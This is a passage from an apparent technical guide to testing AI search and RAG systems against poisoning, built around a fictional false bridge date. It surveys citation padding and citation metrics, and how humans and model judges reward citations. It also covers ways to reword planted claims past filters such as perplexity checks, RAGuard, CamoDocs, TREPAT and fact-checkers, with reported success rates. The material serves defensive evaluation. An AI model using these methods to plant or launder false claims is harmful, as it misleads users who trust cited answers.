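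An attacker can get extra links into an answer by hiding an instruction in a planted note, or by filling the note with references that the model copies. A developer whose system competes for users' votes also has a reason to add links. But systems also produce unsupported citations without an attacker. In 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four AI search engines. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, about half of the statements had no supporting citation, and only about 75% of the citations supported the statement beside them. A tester therefore has to count the unsupported citations in a run without the planted note before blaming any on the note.

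### Invented, irrelevant and nearly supporting references

An invented reference cites a source that does not exist, such as a made-up yearbook article about the bridge. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe such references as relatively easy to spot. If an answer cites retrieved passages by number, ordinary code can check that each number matches a passage.

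An irrelevant reference links to a real page unrelated to the claim, such as one about the city's tram fares. The link works and the site may be respectable, so a reader has to search the page to find out that it doesn't mention the opening date.

The bad citations that are hardest to catch are those that nearly support the claim. A genuine archive page might say that trams first crossed the Ostrel Bridge in 1931, four years after it opened. A reader skimming the page will find both the bridge and the year. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found similar cases when they inspected citations that did not support the claims attached to them. Some models had invented a connection to the page or cited a loosely related source, while others had drawn an inference that differed slightly from what the page said.

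### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that scores citations automatically. It splits an answer into sentences $s_1,\dots,s_n$, where $s_i$ cites a set of passages $C_i$. An entailment model $\phi$ takes a text and a sentence, and outputs 1 if the text implies the sentence and 0 otherwise.

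Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and follow from their cited passages taken together:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{I}\big[C_i\neq\emptyset\ \text{and}\ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i),s_i)=1\big]$$

Citation precision is the share of citations that do some work. A citation $c$ is irrelevant if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence without it:

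$$\phi(c,s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(\text{concat}(C_i\setminus\{c\}),s_i)=1$$

A citation counts towards precision only if its sentence passes the recall test and the citation is not irrelevant.

Suppose an answer about the bridge has four sentences, each with one citation. Three citations support their sentences, and the fourth follows the false date without supporting it. Recall and precision are both 3/4. The attacker then adds six irrelevant citations, and precision falls to 3/10. As long as the extra text doesn't cause errors in the entailment model, recall stays at 3/4 because the same three sentences still have support, so a tester who checked only recall would miss the padding.

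Gao and colleagues allow at most three citations per sentence because additional ones usually did not help. This cap limits padding but does not prevent it. Four sentences can still hold 12 citations, so the attacker could lower precision to 3/12 without changing recall.

Other kinds of padding raise both scores. If the attacker adds three trivial sentences, each with a correct citation, recall and precision rise from 3/4 to 6/7, although the date still has no support. Wallat and colleagues describe a similar real answer about a novel, which has citations for the word "novel" and for the book's title, already given in the question, but none for the fact the user asked about. They warn that such low-value citations can heavily skew an average.

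Citation recall and precision don't measure truth. If the answer gives 1931 and cites three planted notes that also give 1931, both scores are perfect because every citation supports the sentence. ALCE accepts redundant support by design, because people often cite several sources for an important claim. Gao and colleagues also found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by copying the top passage and citing it, which is why ALCE scores fluency and correctness separately. A system that copied a planted note would do equally well on citations.

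Gao and colleagues report that the automatic scores correlate strongly with human judgments. They measured this correlation on ordinary answers, so it does not show how well an entailment model would perform when an attacker tries to fool it with a page that nearly supports the claim.

### Evidence that readers reward irrelevant citations

On the Search Arena website, people put their own questions to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better response. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025. They analysed them with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the chance that response A beats response B from the strength $\theta$ of each system and the difference in some feature $x$, such as the number of citations:

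$$\Pr(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+\beta\,(x_A-x_B)\big)$$

Responses with more citations tended to win, with a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.209. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked each claim against the page cited for it. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Between two equally strong systems, a one-unit lead in supporting citations on the study's normalized scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, while the same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, so there is no clear sign that voters punished them.

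These are correlations. A response that makes more claims has room for more citations of both kinds, and voters may have liked the extra content. An experiment that adds links to a fixed text avoids this problem.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Participants read AI-generated answers to questions on topics such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they were. Reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. The effect was the same whether the links were valid or hallucinated, and it was larger for people with less education.

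*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that let 303 participants ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the system cited links from a web search on the answer, while for others it picked links at random from those it had found for earlier participants' questions.

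Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. Random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones, so they raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. According to the abstract, the increase in trust held even when citations were random, but this gain is small. The group sizes and the spread of the ratings suggest a standard error of about 0.1, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person rated ten answers. Li and Aral's experiment gives better evidence that bad links can raise trust.

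Ding and colleagues' results also suggest that an attacker gains little from adding links beyond the first. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. People were also more likely to check at least one citation when they saw five (59 of 101) than when they saw one (24 of 96).

Participants checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), where checking meant only moving the mouse over a citation to see its address. When they checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from that for answers with no citations. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, so the comparison does not show how much checking changed their trust.

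### Why researchers preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found what looks like the opposite result. They analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers had made between pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. The researchers had access to the cited sources. The analysis controlled for the length of each answer and how much of its content was unique, and it separated the number of citations from their diversity:

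$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

$p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$. A one-standard-deviation increase in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In a smaller set of 169 choices by PhD-level annotators, the effects were +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 points for the number of citations.

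Even given this result, researchers might not always punish padding. Four citations to four different pages have a diversity of 2 bits. If an attacker cites one of those pages six more times, diversity falls to 1.36 bits, and both preferences count against the answer. If the six extra citations go to new pages, diversity rises to 3.32 bits, which favours the answer even if all six pages are irrelevant. Whether that outweighs the penalty for more citations depends on how much answers normally vary on each measure.

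This distinction may partly explain the conflict with Search Arena, whose main result is about how many sources a response cites. A response that cites more sources is usually also more diverse, so both groups may have been rewarding variety.

Expertise could explain some of the rest, since researchers know the literature and may see a long string of citations as clutter. Li and Aral found that links had more effect on less educated participants, which is consistent with this, though education is only a rough stand-in for expertise in a subject.

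Access to the sources is a weaker explanation, because Ding and colleagues' participants could also inspect their citations and rarely did. It matters whether people actually read the sources, and the choices that Hou and colleagues analysed do not show how often the researchers making them did this.

The tasks also differed. A researcher comparing two literature reviews has a reason to look at the references, whereas someone who wants to know when a bridge opened may read only the date. No study varied expertise, access and task separately, so the effect of each is unknown. The typical user of the bridge system is probably more like Li and Aral's participants than like a researcher judging a literature review.

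### How four language models judged the same answers

Developers often use a language model instead of human judges because it is cheaper. Hou and colleagues had four models judge the researchers' 12,249 pairs. The models saw the answers but could not open the cited sources. The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changed when each feature increased by one standard deviation. An asterisk marks effects that were not statistically significant.

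| Judge | Citation diversity | Number of citations | Length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | −1.2* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4* | +11.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4* | +9.4 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | 0.0* |

All four models rewarded diversity much more than the researchers did. Three also rewarded longer answers. Skywork, the only one trained specifically to compare responses, ignored length but penalized extra citations more than three times as heavily as the researchers did.

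If a tester used one of these models as a grader, the result could therefore depend on which model they chose. If the attacker repeated the same link many times, Skywork might score the answer much lower while Gemma's score hardly changed. Links to many different pages would count in the answer's favor on diversity with all four models. Even Skywork's penalty would not show that it had detected padding, since it could not check whether an extra citation supported anything. AuthorityBench found similar disagreement when models answered questions themselves, with invented citations raising some models' error rates on false claims and lowering others'.

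The smaller set included answers whose citation numbers did not match their reference lists. Human judges penalized these mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation, but none of the four models showed a significant penalty.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference lists while leaving the answers unchanged. Scrambling the words in titles or changing the publication years lowered the models' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong but plausible past years lowered preference more than impossible future years did. Swapping the web addresses, so that each title had the wrong link, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two of the models. The size of the drop therefore did not track how wrong the references were.

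A neatly formatted reference with a misleading link would therefore have a good chance of passing such a grader. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents and clear rules for assessing citations. For the bridge system, the grader should at least receive the cited passages alongside the answer. The tester still has to validate the grader against human labels, as the section on counting attack success explains.

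### When the cited page is not where the answer came from

Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Gao and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT answer from memory, then attaching to each sentence the closest match from 100 retrieved passages. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the answers covered 38.3% of the correct short answers, nearly as many as the 40.4% when ChatGPT read five passages first. But citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT read the passages first. The closest match was usually about the right subject but did not support the sentence.

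Adding citations after the answer is written can also hide an attack. The model might take the false date 1931 from a planted note, and a separate program might then link the sentence to the archive's page about trams. The reader sees the date with a link to a trustworthy site and no trace of the planted note.

Wallat and colleagues distinguish a correct citation, which supports the statement, from a faithful one, which must also be to a document that the model retrieved and that helped cause it to write the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write this from memory and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and the reader cannot tell from the text. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization and found it in up to 57% of citations in their tests.

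van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined how a model decides to add a citation while it is writing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence. If $D$ is that preference, measured as a difference between the model's scores for the two symbols, the effect of copying is

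$$\text{score}=\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}{D_{\text{relevant}}-D_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the copied part fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

The model's decision to cite depended largely on whether the document and the question named the same thing. Copying the activation at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The activations at the point where the model wrote the answer mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They conclude that the model may decide to cite in parallel with answering.

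If larger models work the same way, a page could be cited just for naming the Ostrel Bridge, whether or not the model used its date. But the experiment tested one small model, mostly with a single document, and did not trace how the model produced its answers. It shows that citing can depend on a shallow match, but not how often this leads to an unfaithful citation.

A tester can check faithfulness more directly by removing the cited passage and asking the question again. If the answer changes from 1931 to 1927, the passage probably affected the answer. If it stays at 1931, the date may have come from another passage, or several passages may have supplied it.

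### Which publishers AI search engines cite

A padded answer is more convincing if its links lead to sites readers recognize, and easier to arrange if the attacker can publish on those sites. Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, sorted citations by how hard it is to publish on the cited site, which they call the content-injection barrier. Social platforms and personal sites have a low barrier because anyone can post there. News outlets and companies have a medium barrier, and universities and governments have a high one. Because the study covered political questions, it put the official sites of the party being asked about in a separate group, primary sources.

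In September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues collected 4,200 answers about American and Japanese parties. Low-barrier sites made up 30.9% of Gemini's citations for American questions and 19.9% for Japanese ones. For OpenAI, the share was 7.2% for Japanese questions and, judging from its other categories, at most 8% for American ones. The paper's abstract calls such sites frequently cited and its introduction puts their share at about 30%, but this does not hold for every system.

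The study also measured how closely any sentence in an answer matched any sentence on each cited page. Low-barrier pages were more common among the weak matches than among the strong ones. This is consistent with padding, where an answer cites a page such as a forum thread but takes little from it. However, a weak match can also mean that the model summarized the page in its own words.

Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, repeated the exercise with 3,861 answers from May 2026:

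| System | Low-barrier share, US | Low-barrier share, Japan | Primary-source share, US | Primary-source share, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less | 67.2% | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9% | 17.2% | not stated | not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not stated | not stated | 16.5% | 53.7% |

The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini resembles the one Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found between OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents. None of these three models is its company's newest, so the shares may have changed again.

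The sources cited also depended on the subject of the question. For questions about the governing party in the United States, primary sources made up 10.3% of GPT-5's citations and 0.9% of both Gemini's and Claude's. For opposition parties, the figures were 86.8% for GPT-5, 19.8% for Gemini and 21.3% for Claude. Telling the system about the user's politics barely changed the kinds of site it cited.

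These figures show where an attacker could place text that an AI search engine might cite, but not how often an attack would succeed, because nobody planted any text. They also cover only politics, and a question about a bridge has no party website to serve as a primary source. Gemini would probably be the easier target for an attacker who wanted a link beside "1931", since a forum comment might be enough.

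After controlling for the number of citations, Miroyan and colleagues found that Search Arena responses citing community blogs and social media won slightly more often, and those citing Wikipedia slightly less often. This preference may make links to blogs and social media more useful to attackers. Attackers can also imitate a respected publisher. EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, documented an operation called Doppelganger that built more than 700 fake news sites by copying the designs of real ones. Because designs can be copied, Mochizuki and colleagues classified sites by their addresses and registration records, but a reader who opens a link and sees a familiar layout would have little reason to check either.

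## Rewording a claim to get it past filters

The operator of the bridge system can screen documents before indexing them, or screen retrieved passages before the generator reads them. Whether paraphrase laundering gets a false claim past either filter depends on what that filter measures.

Suppose the operator removes a page containing the sentence "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931" and keeps a copy to compare with new text. The attacker then plants a reworded version, "The crossing at Ostrel was inaugurated in 1931", on a page that makes clear the crossing is the bridge.

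### Six filters and two wordings

Duplicate hashing computes a short code from the exact characters of a text and rejects any text whose code is already on a list. Changing one character produces a different code, so a reworded version of a rejected text gets through.

A word-overlap filter tolerates small changes. One common measure divides the number of words two texts share by the number of different words they contain in total:

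$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The two wordings share four words ("the", "Ostrel", "in" and "1931") out of ten, so they score 0.4. The true sentence "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1927" shares five words out of seven with the removed sentence and scores 0.71. Any threshold low enough to catch the reworded false claim would therefore also reject the true sentence.

The two wordings should have similar embeddings, so a filter that compares embeddings should catch the second. It would probably also reject the city archive's page, which makes the same statement with a different year.

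A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts poorly. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$, perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.8. If an attacker replaces the last token with one whose probability is 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 20. The filter therefore catches scrambled strings, such as those in the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, but both bridge sentences are ordinary English and should pass.

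An operator can also use a language model to check whether a passage looks poisoned. The model may flag an instruction, garbled text or a claim that contradicts its training data. Both bridge sentences would probably pass, because neither contains an instruction or garbled text, and no model's training data includes the date of a fictional bridge.

A fact-checker that retrieves its own evidence is the only one of the six that tests whether the claim is true. It turns the claim into search queries, reads the results and gives a verdict. It should reject both wordings if it finds the pages that give 1927 and the attacker has not also poisoned the collection it searches. The second wording is harder to check, because a search for "the crossing at Ostrel" might return pages about a ferry.

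| Filter | "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931" | "The crossing at Ostrel was inaugurated in 1931" |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate hashing | caught | missed |
| Word overlap with the removed page | caught | missed |
| Embedding similarity to the removed page | caught | probably caught, along with honest pages |
| Perplexity | missed | missed |
| Model asked to spot poisoned text | probably missed | probably missed |
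| Fact-checker with its own evidence | should be caught | should be caught if the search finds the right pages |

### Fluent text and the perplexity test

In *Adversarial Decoding*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) generated documents to plant that are readable and easy to retrieve. Their method writes a document one token at a time. At each step, a language model proposes likely next tokens, and the method keeps the ten partial texts that score best on readability and similarity to the target questions. It scores readability by asking a model whether the text is readable and measuring how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no".

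The documents were tested against two filters. One rejected any text with a higher perplexity than 99% of real documents. The other had GPT-4o rate readability from 0 to 5 and rejected anything below 2, a cutoff that 97% of real documents passed. BEAST, an earlier method used for comparison, aims for low perplexity but not readability. The perplexity filter caught 40.0% of BEAST's documents and the readability filter caught 81.8%, so a text can have normal perplexity and still be unreadable.

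For the new method, the rates were 13.3% and 0%. The perplexity filter flagged these documents about 13 times as often as it would flag real ones, so the claim in the paper's abstract that fluency and readability cannot automatically distinguish them from natural documents is too strong. Some of the documents also contained an explicit order to express an opinion, which a detector for injected instructions might have caught.

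Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write planted text. During training, a text earned a higher reward if:

- substitute retrievers scored it as similar to the question
- a substitute generator gave the false answer after reading it
- it still worked when the question was reworded
- its perplexity was low

The training also cut texts in two at random and rewarded the more effective piece, so that a planted text could still work after a system split it into chunks. With one planted text of about 31 words per question, the attack succeeded for 88% of questions about the Harry Potter books when Llama 3 8B wrote the answers.

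The planted texts had an average perplexity of 13.1, compared with 23.4 for the genuine collection. A filter that rejects high perplexity would therefore remove genuine passages before most of the planted ones. When Hu and colleagues left out the reward for fluency, the planted texts' average rose to 64.1.

Badly written text can still have low perplexity. One of the published texts gives the same answer three times in 20 words, partly in broken English. Repetition lowers perplexity because repeated words are easier for a model to predict. A readability filter might have caught this text, but Hu and colleagues tested only perplexity, reranking and paraphrasing as defences. With reranking, the attack still succeeded for 78% of questions.

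### What RAGuard catches and misses

An attacker can also hide odd language beside normal language. If half a note is scrambled and half is fluent, the note's average score may look acceptable. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence called RAGuard that scores the halves separately. RAGuard retrieves more passages than the generator needs, removes suspicious ones and passes on the best of the rest.

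RAGuard splits each passage $R$ into a first part and a second part, and computes $f$, the logarithm of perplexity, for each. It then applies two tests:

$$\text{PD}(R)=f(R^{\text{pre}})-f(R^{\text{post}}),\qquad \text{PM}(R)=\max\big(f(R^{\text{pre}}),f(R^{\text{post}})\big)$$

If a scrambled opening scores 6 and the fluent sentence after it scores 3, the difference (PD) is 3, which would be unusual for an honest passage. If both halves are scrambled and score 6, PD is 0, but the maximum (PM) is still 6. The two halves of a note containing either bridge sentence might score 3.1 and 3.0, and the note would pass both tests.

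A third test rejects passages whose embeddings are unusually similar to the question's. It is meant to catch notes that copy the question, as those in PoisonedRAG do. Rewording a note can make it less similar to the question, but that also makes it less likely to be retrieved. The test can also reject legitimate pages, because the page most similar to "When did the Ostrel Bridge open?" may be one that gives the correct date.

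RAGuard sets its thresholds from a random sample of the corpus, for example by treating the most extreme 2.5% of scores as suspicious. This cannot work as written for similarity, because the top 2.5% of the Natural Questions corpus is about 67,000 passages, and nearly every retrieved passage would be among them. An operator would need to set the similarity threshold from legitimate passages retrieved for other questions.

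Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard was effective against six attacks, including two adaptive ones. They also prove a lower bound on the system's accuracy when the generator receives $k$ passages. If $x$ is the share of passages that are poisoned and survive the filters, and $x$ is below one half,

$$\text{accuracy}\ \geq\ 1-\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-x\right)^2 x\,k\right)$$

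With five passages, this bound peaks at about 3%, at $x=1/6$, so the proof guarantees almost nothing for a system like the one in the bridge case. The proof also multiplies the miss rates of the three tests to estimate how many poisoned texts survive, which assumes that the tests fail independently. But fluency gets a paraphrase past both perplexity tests, so more poisoned texts could survive than the proof estimates.

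### Planted text that leaves out the question

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng et al., 2026) showed that a simple filter stops attacks that copy the question. The filter slides a window the length of the question along each passage, measures what share of the characters match in order, and removes the passage if the best score exceeds 0.8. If the question is "When did the Ostrel Bridge open?", a passage that begins by repeating it scores 1 and is removed. The sentence "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931" matches 22 of the question's 32 characters, scores 0.69 and passes.

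On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 8B generating the answers, this filter limited PoisonedRAG's success rate to 7.6% and CorruptRAG's to 5.5%. With no attack, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and by about three points on MS-MARCO. Some legitimate pages also repeat users' questions, for instance as FAQ headings.

An attacker can get around the character match by rewording the copied question. Jung and colleagues tested this against a stronger filter that used a small language model to check for the question or a close paraphrase. Rewording did little to help, as PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and a plain prompt injection succeeded only 6% to 8% of the time.

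The CamoDocs attack leaves the question out of its planted documents. It joins part of a harmless text about the subject to part of a text supporting the false answer. It then replaces words in the harmless part to spread out the planted documents' embeddings, because the TrustRAG defence looks for tight clusters of similar passages. The attacker plants ten documents per question, and the system retrieves five passages. Against the character-matching filter, CamoDocs succeeded for 75.2% of HotpotQA questions.

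The advantage did not hold on every benchmark. These are average success rates across seven defences, with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 43.9% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| CamoDocs | 60.8% | 31.6% | 24.7% |

Jung and colleagues also report averages of 61.8% against GPT-5.4 mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5, but they ran those tests only on HotpotQA, where CamoDocs does best.

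Leaving out the question makes the planted text harder to retrieve. When Jung and colleagues put it back, the average on MS-MARCO rose to 46.9%, but the success rate against the character-matching filter fell from 27.7% to 11.9%. The attacker also faces a geometric limit. If $e_1,\dots,e_m$ are the embeddings of the planted passages, $c$ is their average and $q$ is the embedding of the question, then

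$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|e_j-q\|^2=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|e_j-c\|^2+\|c-q\|^2$$

The left side measures how far the passages lie from the question, and the first term on the right measures how widely they spread. The spread cannot exceed the distance from the question, so passages that all lie very close to the question must also lie close to one another.

TrustRAG held CamoDocs to 29.1% on HotpotQA, but it can also remove much of the legitimate evidence. On NeoQA, a benchmark of news articles about invented events, it discarded 91.5% of the retrieved articles when there was no attack. Accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%, close to the 3.3% the model scored without any documents. The bridge system would also depend on retrieved pages.

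One of the seven defences was a language model that judged whether each passage was legitimate evidence. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 8B, the plain injection succeeded on 31.4% of questions against this filter, compared with 70.1% when reranking was the only defence. But PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 60.0% against the filter, and CamoDocs on 71.2%. These results fit the prediction for the bridge sentences, since a model can recognize an instruction in a passage more easily than a false statement.

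A perplexity filter might have worked well against CamoDocs, but none of the seven defences was one. The CamoDocs documents had an average perplexity of about 401 under GPT-2, even after a step that cut it by almost half. In one example, a passage about a musician contains unrelated words such as "Skype" and "Snapchat".

### TREPAT and classifiers that judge the text alone

Many online platforms use classifiers, models trained to label posts as credible or not, usually without looking anything up. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) introduced TREPAT in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. TREPAT rewords a text until a classifier changes its label.

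TREPAT has a language model reword the text one fragment at a time. A program then compares the two versions and splits the rewording into individual edits. In the bridge sentence, one edit might replace "opened" with "was inaugurated". TREPAT tries combinations of edits and keeps the five versions that most reduce the classifier's confidence in its original label. It stops when the label changes or after 50 queries, a limit meant to approximate the number of posts a platform might allow in a day. A simpler version of TREPAT submits whole rewordings instead of selecting edits.

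The table shows how often each method changed the label given by BERT, a 2018 language model that the researchers trained for each task. The last column gives the best result among three methods that replace single words.

| Text | Average length | Whole rewordings | Selected edits | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked for propaganda | 24 words | 56.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| Claims with evidence | 41 words | 64.4% | 44.4% | 30.9% |
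| Threads checked for rumours | 320 words | 17.1% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| Articles checked for extreme partisanship | 709 words | 30.0% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Larger and newer classifiers were not necessarily harder to fool. The most effective instructions were to make news and encyclopedia text more informal and social media posts more formal. This suggests that the classifiers had partly learned to recognize writing style, which an attacker can change without changing the claim.

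The attack is less practical than these rates suggest. TREPAT needs the classifier's numerical score, whereas an ordinary user sees only whether a post was accepted. Przybyła and colleagues chose this requirement so that platforms could test their own filters with the method but outsiders could not use it directly. In the task with claims and evidence, TREPAT could also reword the evidence, which someone who controls only the claim cannot do.

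### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

Rewording should matter less to a fact-checker that looks up the answer, but it can still disrupt the search or the reasoning that follows. To disrupt the search, *DECEIVE-AFC* replaced names with indirect descriptions or used rare synonyms. To disrupt the reasoning, it added irrelevant facts, conditions or double negatives. It also turned single facts into chains of inferences. For the bridge, the reworded claim might say that the structure that replaced the Ostrel ferry opened the year after 1930, so the fact-checker has to identify the structure and work out the date.

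The experiment used 1,642 claims, about half of them true, and three fact-checkers that search the web:

| Fact-checker | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy on reworded claims | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 18.8% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 31.4% |

The fall from 78.7% to 53.7% reported in the paper's abstract is for DEFAME alone. The other two systems lost about 15 percentage points each. About half the claims were true, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, and LEMMA and DEFAME did little better than that on the reworded claims.

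The researchers developed the rewordings against a substitute fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search. The rewordings cut its accuracy from 90.5% to 57.4%. The researchers say its accuracy started high because it could often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and a verdict. Part of the fall may have come from rewordings that made this fact-check harder to find. A fact-checker working on the Ostrel Bridge would have no published fact-check to find, so it would have to compare the claim with ordinary history pages from the start.

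*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who sees only a fact-checking system's true-or-false verdict and can submit ten rewordings per claim. One language model rewords the claim. When an attempt fails, a second model uses the earlier attempts to revise the first model's instructions. The test used 500 political statements that the website PolitiFact had checked, and counted successes only on statements that the system under attack had judged correctly before rewording.

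| Fact-checker | Accuracy on original claims | Attack success rate | Success rate after simplifying the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 71.2% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
| Verifact | 82.4% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 61.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity | 86.2% | 20.0% | 10.4% |

The average success rate was 46.9%, but it falls to 30.2% without ClaimBuster, which often replied that it did not have enough information. The researchers counted this reply as a wrong answer, but an operator who rejected every claim the fact-checker could not confirm would still have blocked those claims.

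Most of the success came from rewording alone. Without the second model, the attack still succeeded 14.6% of the time against Perplexity and 35.9% against Verifact. The successful rewordings were 28% to 54% longer than the originals and much harder to read. They were also more predictable to GPT-2, with an average perplexity between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the original statements, so a perplexity filter would have been more likely to flag the human wording.

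These fact-checkers used models such as GPT-4o mini, which are several generations old, so today's systems may resist rewording better. The results still weaken the prediction that a fact-checker should catch both bridge sentences, because a change of wording can stop the system from finding existing evidence or applying it correctly.

### Paraphrasing as a defence

A defender can also reword the user's question, the retrieved passages, or both. Rewriting the question before the search can change which passages the system retrieves. Rewriting the passages before they reach the generator doesn't affect retrieval, but it can remove wording that influences the generator.

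Paraphrasing works best against attacks that depend on an exact string. If a planted note contains a scrambled sequence of tokens chosen to affect a particular model, paraphrasing the note will probably destroy the sequence. But an accurate paraphrase of "The crossing at Ostrel was inaugurated in 1931" will still clearly state the same false date.

Hu and colleagues measured this with Confundo and Llama 3 8B:

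| What the system rewrote | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| The question | 81% |
| The retrieved passages | 76% |
| Both | 73% |

With Qwen3 8B, which belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the planted text, the success rate fell only from 88% to 83%. Confundo's training included reworded questions, so it was partly prepared for this defence. Earlier attacks lost 40% to 50% of their effectiveness when users reworded their questions, so an operator who tested paraphrasing only against those attacks would overestimate how well it works.

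The last column of the CAMOUFLAGE table shows a related defence, in which GPT-4o rewrote each claim in simpler language before it reached the fact-checker. This cut the attack's success rate by 40% to 65% in relative terms. Simplification probably worked better here than paraphrasing did against Confundo because CAMOUFLAGE succeeded by making claims complicated. Confundo's text states the false answer plainly, so simplification would have little to remove.

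Bethany and colleagues applied the simplification only to rewordings that had already fooled a fact-checker, so their test does not show how often simplifying would cause errors on ordinary claims, or how an attacker who knew about it would respond. In a RAG system, rewriting can also distort accurate evidence. If the archive's page says that the bridge opened to pedestrians in 1927 and to trams in 1931, a careless rewrite might merge the two dates.

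### When the rewrite no longer makes the claim

An attacker can get almost any claim past a filter by changing the claim's meaning. For example, the Ostrel Bridge opened in 1927, so "The Ostrel Bridge opened in 1931" is false. If a tester rewords it as "The Ostrel Bridge was open by 1935", a fact-checker should pass it, because the new claim is true. Counting this as a successful rewording would mean recording a correct verdict as a failure.

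The attack in *DECEIVE-AFC* normally includes a check that discards rewordings whose meaning has drifted. Without that check, 43.3% of the rewordings changed the substitute fact-checker's verdict, but only 23.1% both changed the verdict and passed the final validity tests, so nearly half of the apparent successes were invalid. With the check, 42.1% changed the verdict and 36.6% did both.

Similarity scores are a weak test of meaning, because a rewording that accidentally changed 1931 to 1927 could still score very high. A stricter test is whether each sentence implies the other. "The bridge opened in 1931" implies that it was open by 1935, but not the reverse, so the rewording about 1935 fails. *DECEIVE-AFC* required this two-way match while developing its rewordings. In the final count, it required only that the two claims not contradict each other, and human reviewers checked the cases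 that had failed the stricter test.

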